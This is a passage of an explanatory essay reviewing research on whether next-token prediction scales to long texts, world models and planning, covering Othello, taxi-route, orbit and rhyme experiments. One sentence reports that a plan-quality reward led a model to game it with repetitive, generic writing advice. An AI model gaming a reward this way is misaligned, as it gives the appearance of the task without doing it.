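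In a training set of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of a size around 1/√P. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the real correlation is larger than this, so the two are equal at the greatest usable distance, or horizon. Setting 1/n^β equal to 1/√P and solving for n gives a horizon that grows as

P^(1/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues then assume that a model quickly learns to make good use of everything within its horizon. Most of its avoidable loss, the loss above what unlimited context would allow, then comes from not using text beyond the horizon. That part shrinks as P^(−γ/(2β)), a scaling law for data whose exponent is calculated entirely from the statistics of the text.

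They measured β and γ in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last three rows of the table follow from those two measurements.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, for fading correlations | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| γ, for falling conditional entropy | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Fall in avoidable loss with 10 times the data | 35% | 28% |
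| Data needed for a horizon 10 times as long | 58 times as much | 76 times as much |
| Fall in avoidable loss with a horizon 10 times as long | 53% | 46% |

In TinyStories, the correlation between tokens is about 7.6 times weaker when they are ten times as far apart. The noise shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, so detecting the weaker correlation takes 7.6², or about 58, times as much text. The figure for WikiText is less certain and could be anywhere from about 36 to 160 within the margin of error for β.

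Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on growing amounts of each text. The loss fell at close to the rate the theory predicted, though they had not adjusted the theory to fit. They also plotted the loss separately for each context length and rescaled the curves using β and γ. The rescaled curves nearly coincided, as they should if more data mainly extends the horizon.

If the same rule held from a passage of 100 tokens to a book of 100,000, the horizon would have to grow a thousandfold, which would take between 190,000 and 440,000 times as much data. Cagnetta and colleagues do not claim that the rule extends this far. The horizons in their experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, and in WikiText the correlations fade differently beyond about 32 tokens. They also think another architecture might learn the same structure from less data.

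The illustration does show that premise 4 leaves out how much data there is to learn from at each length. A book may be just a longer sequence, but its long-range structure is not necessarily as easy to learn as grammar, because there are fewer examples of it. A collection of a billion tokens contains tens of millions of sentences but only about ten thousand books of 100,000 tokens each. Complete records of organisations are scarcer still.

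### Reading whole books

Current models can take in an entire novel at once, so researchers can test directly whether the models use it. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions about 103 novels with the help of language models and online plot summaries. The English novels averaged more than 250,000 tokens. The researchers discarded every question that any of four leading models could answer without the text, because a model may have memorised a famous book during training.

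They then tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025. In one setup, a model received the whole novel. In another, the model could search it up to eight times and got three short passages back each time. When the novel fitted within the context length, models scored 4.4 points higher on average with the whole text than with repeated searches, and 10.9 points higher than with a single search. Most models still struggled with texts this long, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception.

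Newer models do better on long inputs. One test, GraphWalks, gives a model a very long list of links between points and asks, for example, which points can be reached from a given start in a certain number of steps. The answer depends on entries scattered throughout the list, and having memorised novels doesn't help the model find it. The website Agentpedia reports the following scores out of 100 for Anthropic's June models, taken from the company's *System Card* (2026).

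| Model | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

A million tokens is about four of the English novels in SagaScale. Both models lose accuracy as the input grows, but the newer one loses less. On an easier version of the task, which asks only for the points that link directly to a given point, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. So finding information in a text this long is close to solved, but combining many scattered pieces still gets harder as the text gets longer.

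These tests measure how well a model can use a long text to answer a specific question. The question indicates what to look for, but a model continuing a book has to identify which earlier details matter at that point without such a cue.

### Predicting the next chapter

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) made the next chapter the prediction target. They collected 30 books published in 2024 or later, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. For each chapter, a model with 7 billion parameters received an outline of the whole story, a summary of the chapters so far, notes on the three main characters, the full text of the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. From these it wrote a detailed plan.

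They trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding each plan according to how much it helped a frozen copy of the same model predict the real next chapter. They measured this by the percentage fall in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. The plans made the prediction very slightly worse before training, but afterwards they lowered perplexity by between 0.6% for historical fiction and 1.7% for science fiction.

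A fall of 1.7% is only about 0.017 nats per token, but over a chapter of 2,000 tokens it adds up to 34 nats, which makes the real chapter hundreds of trillions of times more probable. The average gain per token is small because knowing where a story is going hardly affects most individual words.

From the choices of people who work in creative writing, Gurung and Lapata estimate that a reader would prefer a chapter written with the trained model's plan to one written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to one written with an untrained model's plan 64.7% of the time. Each estimate is based on only about 20 comparisons. Plans that made the real chapter easier to predict also tended to produce chapters that readers liked better, though the correlation was modest, at 0.33.

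Gurung and Lapata also trained the model in the ordinary way, to predict the chapters token by token, which was the experiment's most direct test of the extension argument. The trained model's chapters became repetitive, and readers preferred the untrained model's chapters 85% of the time. This is probably because there were only about 1,000 chapters to learn from, which is enough for a model to memorise but not to learn how novels work. The result may not hold for a much larger collection.

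Even with the best plans, the model-written chapters were much worse than the real ones. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the real chapter, although the model had been given a synopsis of what would happen. The experiment used a small model from 2024, so the size of the gap is out of date. In a follow-up, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), the same kind of reward sometimes led a model to produce repetitive, generic writing advice instead of specific ideas for the chapter.

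### Writing a book

A book also has to stay consistent with itself. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had another model look for contradictions. In one story, a hospital patient is Michael Johnson in the medical records and Robert Wilson on his identity card. GPT-5 had the fewest contradictions, about one in 90,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one in 19,000, and the weakest model had one in 2,700. The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story. In the two models whose probabilities Li and colleagues could examine, contradictions tended to occur in passages where the model was less certain of the next token.

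Such counts depend heavily on the judge. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) found about seven contradictions per 10,000 words in stories by GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model than any Li and colleagues tested. They used a different judge with revised instructions, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Wan and Chen also noticed that a judge reading a very long story overlooks many contradictions, so longer stories can look more consistent than they are. They therefore counted only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words, and checked those words against everything before them.

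Models often miss the requested length when they write a long story in one go. When Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words, 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's first attempts came within 20% of that length, compared with 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. For longer stories, they had the model write an outline first and then one chapter at a time. These results don't show whether a model also plans ahead internally as it writes.

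They compared two ways of carrying information from one chapter to the next. In the simpler one, the model rewrites a summary of the story after each chapter. In the other, which they developed, it keeps structured notes with three parts: the current situation of each character, past events that may matter later, and promises to the reader that the story still has to keep, such as an unexplained clue. It changes individual entries and leaves the rest alone. It can also search earlier chapters and correct them, but it doesn't otherwise see their text. These are the contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna:

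| Length of story in words | Rewritten summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

For a short story, the summary works as well as structured notes. Over a novel, the summary loses details that seemed minor but matter in a later chapter, and facts can change from one version to the next. With structured notes, the model was about as consistent at 100,000 words as at 20,000, and its writing-quality scores hardly changed. However, all of these scores come from an AI judge. If the last part of each story is typical of the whole, a 100,000-word novel would still contain about 70 contradictions.

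The notes summarise what matters for the rest of the text, as a belief state does, but they are stored outside the network. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely searched earlier chapters and relied mostly on its notes. The results support the conclusion of the extension argument, since models can now produce book-length text without becoming much less consistent along the way. They give weaker support to premise 4, because the model never processes the book as one long sequence. It writes a series of chapters, each short enough to handle, and uses the outline and notes to keep them consistent with each other. Wan and Chen preferred this to training a model on longer texts because good training material of that length is extremely scarce and the compute needed for training grows with the square of the length.

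## Do models that predict text learn how the world works?

Premise 2 of the extension argument is that a model has to represent whatever produced a text to predict it well. This is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a novel or a news article. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small artificial worlds, such as a board game or a street map, where researchers know the exact state at every moment and can compare it with what the model has learned.

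### What counts as a world model

*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. If the data are the moves of a chess game, the hidden state is the position of the pieces. Recent research has converged on this working definition.

Sutskever's argument needs a stronger kind of representation, one that also helps with new questions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. It defines a world model as a set of possible states together with a rule that assigns a state to every input. A model that has learned the world model should rely on those states when it learns a new task. It should give the same answer for two inputs with the same state and be able to give different answers for inputs with different states.

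To test for a world model, researchers usually begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the state from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. So researchers also change the activations until the probe reads a different state, and check whether the model's predictions change to match. Another test is to pose problems that the surface patterns of the training data don't cover, such as a detour on a familiar route.

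Counting a model's valid predictions isn't enough to show that it has learned how a world works. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a world with a finite number of states, a model has recovered the rules if it always identifies exactly which tokens can come next. But a model that is nearly always right may have learned nothing. The paper's example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that chooses columns at random has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

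### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. A list of moves records where players put their discs but not which discs have flipped since. The legal moves depend on the discs' current colours.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each move was a token naming one of the 60 playable squares, and the model never saw a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorisation, they trained another model on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

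A nonlinear probe could tell from the activations whether a square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such a probe might compute the board itself instead of finding it in the network, but two results make this unlikely. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network, which also carries some information about the moves. And *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that a much simpler linear probe works too, if the discs are labeled as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), even transformers with a single layer represent the board in this linear way.

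Li and colleagues then edited the activations in 1,000 positions so that the probe read one square differently. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves and missed legal ones as errors. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that can't occur in a real game, so the model could not have been recalling similar games. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar results for chess.

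Othello models do less well when they must learn something new about the board. Vafa and colleagues assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board and trained models further on 100 examples. A model that bases its answers on the board should then give the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70, and one with no previous training scored 0.71. The trained model was also worse at distinguishing different boards, particularly those with the same legal moves.

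Learning to predict moves can still help with other tasks. The transformer trained this way reached 96% accuracy in identifying which player has more discs, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. The model has information about the board and uses it to choose moves, but doesn't reliably use that information to learn a new task from only a few examples.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

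In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues turned Manhattan taxi rides into text. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, another on slightly varied shortest routes, and a third on random walks.

All three models did well on ordinary tests. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of the models' turns with other legal turns chosen at random, much as a closed road forces a driver to detour. The table shows how many of the resulting routes stayed on real streets and reached the destination.

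| Chance of a detour at each turn | Model trained on shortest routes | Model trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The random-walk model did much better but failed another test. Two routes to the same intersection can be continued in the same ways. The random-walk model accepted the same continuations for both routes only about half of the time, and the shortest-route model did so about 10% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

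Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the model's activations at least 90% of the time. They could predict from the activations which intersection a turn would lead to with 89% accuracy. When they edited the model's internal representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection, one move from the destination, the model chose the right move from the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit. The model also tracked the direction of the destination. When they removed that information, the taxi stayed on real streets but had trouble reaching distant places.

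The model made mistakes because it lost track of the taxi's position on its map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, so when the signal for the true position is weak, a wrong intersection can be more active. This happened mostly on rides unlike the training data, when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still far from its goal. On routes with detours, strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the success rate from 63% to 72%. A model can therefore have a good map even when its routes suggest otherwise.

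This reply doesn't hold for the models trained on shortest routes. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the model trained on exact shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on varied ones. The model trained on random walks did much better, probably not mainly because it had more data. The varied routes contained 14 times as many tokens as the exact ones but brought little improvement, while the random walks contained less than three times as many as the varied routes and brought a large one. Random walks constantly show what happens after a wrong turn, which shortest routes seldom do. Vafa and colleagues saw the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games could handle forced changes of move and one trained on championship games could not, though the championship model had also seen far fewer games.

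Human writing is somewhat like the shortest routes, since people usually write with a purpose and leave out dead ends. But it covers a far wider range of situations than taxi rides do.

Changing the training goal helps somewhat. Beckmann and colleagues examined a model trained with Teoh and colleagues' method, in which the model also learns to predict its own next internal state. They could predict the next intersection from this model's activations 95% of the time, compared with 82% for a model of the same size trained only to predict next tokens.

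### Planetary orbits

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts orbits also learns the law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and assigned a token to each interval. The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

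Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses m₁ and m₂ and on the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all wrong. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and didn't involve distance. For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the force from the most similar known cases. The same search, applied to its predictions, recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

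They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at 10 of those times, and had to fill in the remaining forces. The models were not told that these numbers were forces. The results were mostly poor, although all three models could state Newton's law if asked. The test may have measured recognition of the problem more than knowledge of the physics.

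In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the tokens. Two neighbouring positions can fall into different intervals, and at the start of training their tokens are no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system. The model therefore had to learn the geometry of space from scratch, and learned it only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the model would learn to recover from small errors.

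The result then depended on the context length. A model given only the last two positions represented the force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions are enough for Newton's law because, when they are close together in time, they also give the velocity. A model given 100 positions represented the force less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9, but represented the ellipse almost perfectly. It had learned Kepler's description and predicted the next position by extending the ellipse.

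The model with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. This is a problem for premise 2, since the better predictor had the poorer representation of the cause. An ellipse is a true and compact description of an orbit, but you can't use it to work out how three stars of similar mass would move around each other. Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits than Vafa and colleagues did, relied on probes, and did not test whether the model with accurate forces would apply them to a new task.

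In some cases, no amount of prediction could reveal the physical law behind the observations. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, describe an object that moves in a circle of radius 1 at a speed of 1. This motion could come from an attraction that weakens with the square of the distance or from a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to the distance. The two laws agree at radius 1, and the object never leaves that radius, so even an endless, perfectly accurate recording fits both. Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 would distinguish them, because its initial acceleration would be 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. Yuan and Liu prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a learner can recover a law only if some available experiment distinguishes it from every alternative.

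This makes the variety of a language model's training data as important as the amount. The model can't run experiments during pretraining, but it can learn from written accounts of millions of them.

### LeCun's case for predicting representations

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that text is the wrong kind of data for learning a world model. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), a company that aims to build world models from video and other sensor data.

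In his talks, LeCun compares the text used to train a large language model with what a child sees. The text is about 10¹⁴ bytes and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, has already taken in about as much data by sight. Much of what the child learns, such as how a cup tips over or how far a blanket stretches, is rarely written down because everybody already knows it.

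LeCun proposes that a model learning from video predict an abstract representation of what comes next, rather than every pixel. In a film of a windy street, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and it hardly matters, but a model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on such details. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, converts the video into a representation without the unpredictable details and predicts the next representation from it. He separately objects to generating text token by token because small errors compound.

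The comparison in bytes is less decisive than it looks, because most of what a child sees changes little from one second to the next, while text describes planets, cells and wars that most children never observe directly. Yuan and Liu's example suggests judging data by which possibilities it can distinguish, and by that measure text and video each have advantages. A child can also intervene by pushing the cup, which neither text nor recorded video allows.

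LeCun's alternative doesn't guarantee a world model either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three systems that predict internal representations, on simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They call a world model faithful if its representation preserves the full physical state and if predicting the next representation gives the same result as letting the real system move and then representing the outcome. None of the three solved the tasks by modelling them faithfully. When the systems learned from images, they often estimated velocities badly, and their predictions drifted from the true motion.

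Only one of the three, LeWM, is a JEPA of the kind LeCun proposes. The others also learned from rewards, and could score well even when their predictions were poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of one of these systems that had learned from rewards, so it planned with its predictions alone. The version that learned from images then did much worse on two of the three tasks. LeWM, which didn't learn from rewards, had to rely on its predictions, and they weren't accurate enough to earn high rewards. The results show that changing what a model predicts doesn't remove the gap between doing a task well and modelling the world behind it, but these systems are small, and the approach may still work at a larger scale.

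*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes a position between LeCun and Sutskever. It argues that next-token prediction on sufficiently diverse data may teach a model how actions lead to consequences, and that further training on records of actions and their results improves that knowledge. These records can also be sequences of tokens, so next-token prediction isn't limited to text.

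### What results in theoretical physics show

AI models trained mainly on text can solve research problems in physics, which would be surprising if text carried too little about the physical world. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluids to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The agents could write and run programs and search the web. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems, at an average cost of about $2.30 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong because the experts' solutions contained errors.

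Many of the problems change the conditions of a published calculation, so copying its formulas gives the wrong answer. One requires the four-dimensional version of a calculation about black holes in five dimensions. Two weaker agents, based on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas, but Astra adapted them correctly. Changing the conditions is much like adding a detour in the taxi experiment, and Astra's success counts heavily against the view that models trained mainly on text can only repeat surface patterns. It also weakens LeCun's objection, at least for the parts of physics that people have written down.

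However, these models used laws that physicists had already worked out from experiments and published, whereas the orbit models had only positions to learn from. Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems even without web search, which suggests to Chandra and colleagues that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The agents could also use a program to do much of the work of tracking a physical system. In one problem, for example, they had to simulate a fluid flowing over a plate and measure the patterns that formed. Developers also train such models with reinforcement learning, so the results can't show how much next-token prediction achieved by itself.

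The scores depend only on final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another theoretical physics benchmark, points out that a correct number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid. No one probed the models' activations for a representation of the physics, the way Li and colleagues did for Othello. The problems also don't involve seeing or handling objects, which is where LeCun expects models trained on text to be weakest.

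The only problem Astra missed, which no other agent solved either, resembles the orbit experiment. The solver is given a curve and has to work backwards to a differential equation that would produce it, as with the prime factors. A single problem is little evidence, especially since the solution also involves some play on the wording of the question.

According to Chandra and colleagues, theoretical physics mainly aims to construct theories, and a calculation with a definite answer comes late in that process. As of October 2026, agents working on their own had not made a notable breakthrough in the field. In the researchers' experience, agents tend to dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting when they have to propose new problems, and are poor at finding a simpler problem that is equally worth solving when one proves too hard. Chandra and colleagues have not measured either weakness,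 and say that other physicists may have had different experiences.

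## Do models trained on next tokens plan ahead?

A model that represents how the world works could use that knowledge to plan, which means choosing a step by working out where it leads. It could do this even though it commits to each token before choosing the next, because it can compute much more at each step than the token it writes.

Predicting the next token well sometimes requires predicting a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word is "a" or "an", and a model can choose reliably only if it has already predicted "accountant". A transformer can also reuse such results, because attention gives it access to activations from earlier positions. During training, the loss on a late token changes the earlier calculations that fed into it, so a model can learn to prepare for words it won't write for some time.

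Researchers look for this preparation much as they look for world models. They train probes to predict later output from the model's activations, or alter the activations and see whether the continuation changes. A successful probe is again weak evidence by itself. If a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, although counting takes no planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives this example and sets two stricter conditions. The model must internally represent a later word, and that representation must cause it to write the word (forward planning). The same representation must also shape the words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" anyway, so this wouldn't count as backward planning.

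Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences like the one about the accountant. The two smallest always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct. They then looked for features, patterns in the activations that correspond to a recognisable concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching off such features made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the mistakes, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

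### Rhyming verse

In the accountant example, the model looks only one word past the next. Rhyming verse requires looking further ahead, since the second line of a couplet has to make sense and rhyme with the first. A model could write a sensible line and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write towards it. Anthropic's researchers had guessed that their model Claude wrote word by word without much forethought.

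*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, can plan a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, since a comparison is an easy way to connect hunger to a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit".

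They also added features for words unrelated to the poem. One couplet began with the moon's gentle light and originally ended in "the peaceful night". With a feature for "green" added, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, they tried the intervention at each token in turn, and it worked only at the line break.

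This is strong evidence that the model planned in those poems. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some features. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present cases where it worked.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, have since looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models, whose internals anyone can examine. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added it to the model's activations at the end of a new first line. Nearly all of the models then used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The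 words before the rhyme changed too. For example, one model's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

A simpler possible explanation for many of these models is that they choose the rhyme only at the end of the second line, using their record of how the first line ended. Changing that record could then change the rhyme even if the model hadn't planned it. To separate this explanation from planning, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, intervened at the last word of the first line and at the line break after it. Their probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to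 the new rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, responded almost only to changes at the last word, so they made little or no use of the rhyme information at the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen found that near the end of a couplet's second line, Qwen3 retrieves the sound it has to match from the end of the first. Changing that sound altered the rhyme and some of the words before it, but those words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. The largest models sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", but seldom a whole line. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found even less planning in small open models. Replacing all the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

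Maar and colleagues found some evidence that the earlier words of a line lead towards its rhyme. When they showed models a second line on its own, without its last word, the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. The subject of the poem might explain part of this, since a line about a bird is likely to end in "sing". Next-token training can therefore produce a model that plans a line of verse, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku or Gemma-3-27B, but it doesn't do so reliably. Size alone doesn't decide whether it does, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

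### How far ahead the activations reach

Verse makes planning easy to find because the form fixes where the rhyme has to go. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes got steadily worse at predicting tokens further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than guessing from how common each token is.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, ran a similar test on two models that reason in writing before they answer. They used twelve kinds of task, from common-sense questions to competition mathematics. The models were Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning, because they expected a specialised model to show planning at its best. They trained probes on the activations at each token of the reasoning to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

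A prediction counted as correct if the actual token was among the probe's five most probable ones. For the specialised model, accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then generally declined up to the eighth, especially on knowledge questions. It held up better on Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern, so one step looks much like the next. In Parity, the model has to work out whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list, and in Cycle, whether a path connects two points. Probes of Qwen3-32B's activations predicted later tokens less accurately than those of the specialised model on every task, and much less accurately on Parity and Cycle.

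Some of this decline is unavoidable because a model's activations can't contain the results of random choices it hasn't made yet. This doesn't explain Ma and Rui's result, since their models always took the most probable token.

The probe generally could not predict the length of the reasoning well from the activations at its start. Parity and a task about finding the largest sum within a list of numbers were exceptions. In both, a longer list takes longer to work through, so the probe could have relied on the length of the input. The predictions were poor in Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on how far apart the two points are.

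The probe also could not detect the final answer until late. On Parity, when the model had one digit left to count, the probe was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. Once the model had counted that digit, the probe's accuracy rose to 97% for the specialised model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. The last digit had been in the prompt all along, so the model could have worked out the answer earlier by looking one step ahead.

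On easier questions, a hint of the answer often showed up in the first few tokens. The hint was less accurate than the answer the model gave when it had to reply immediately, so Xu and colleagues regard it as a rough impression, not the result of a plan. Still, using the hint to decide when to skip the reasoning let Qwen3-32B do so on 16% of common-sense questions and 12% of general knowledge questions, while its average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 points. Probes can miss information that a network stores in a form they can't read, so these results may underestimate how far ahead the models compute.

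### How many steps can a model plan without writing them down?

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, avoided this problem by giving models a puzzle that they can solve only by looking ahead. For example, three paths might lead away from a point A, namely B–C–D, E–F–G and H–I–J. The model sees the individual connections in random order and has to name the first point on the way from A to G. Nothing about B, E or H by itself shows which is right, so the model has to trace the path back from G to F to E, and then answer "E" without writing anything else. The number of points on each path sets the depth of the planning, which is three here. Earlier researchers had reported that next-token training fails completely on a related puzzle, the path-star task.

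Each model was trained on puzzles of a single depth and scored during training only on its final answer. The table shows the greatest depth at which models did detectably better than guessing.

| Model | How it learned the task | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | further training on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off | no examples | 5 |
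| GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off | examples in the prompt | 7 |

GPT-4o is far larger than the small transformer but discovered how to plan only two steps further ahead. Larger models mainly improved at handling more paths rather than longer ones.

Language models have more trouble discovering a method than carrying it out. Further training on puzzles of depth six, seven or eight never raised a model above chance, but the best models trained on shallower puzzles beat chance at depths up to eight. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mix of shallow and deep puzzles learned to search at least 15 steps ahead.

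Training on a single depth makes the method hard to discover because a partly correct search doesn't lower the loss. Suppose a path has six points and the model traces it back correctly but stops one step short. It still can't identify the first step from A, so its answer is no better than a guess. Models quickly learned to name one of A's neighbours, then either found the whole method or made no further progress.

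Planning is probably easier to learn from human writing than from these puzzles. Human writing contains easy and hard cases of many problems, as the mixed puzzles did, and usually offers local clues that these puzzles lack by design. The results therefore don't show that seven steps is the limit for everything a model can do without writing out its steps, but they do suggest that making a model larger does little by itself to help it plan further ahead.

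### Planning in writing

When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained models to write out the search, the models solved puzzles 20 steps deep, the deepest tested, after only 20 training updates. For example, a model could write that G connects to F, F to E and E to A, and then answer "E". Each line takes one simple lookup, and the model never has to work out the whole path internally.

A model with short foresight in its activations can't look far ahead before writing something down, but it can still build a long plan by continuing from each step it has written. It can also write an outline and return to it thousands of tokens later, as GPT-5.6 Luna did with its novels, as long as the outline is still in its context window. If a step leads to a dead end, the model can detect this from the text and try another. The probes on Parity found no sign of the answer until the last digit, yet the model reached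 the answer by counting one digit at a time.

Written reasoning is also hard to replace. In a serial task, each step needs the result of the previous one. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a few tokens. Letting the model produce meaningless filler tokens before it answers doesn't help either, because filler lets the network do more calculations in parallel but not more in sequence.

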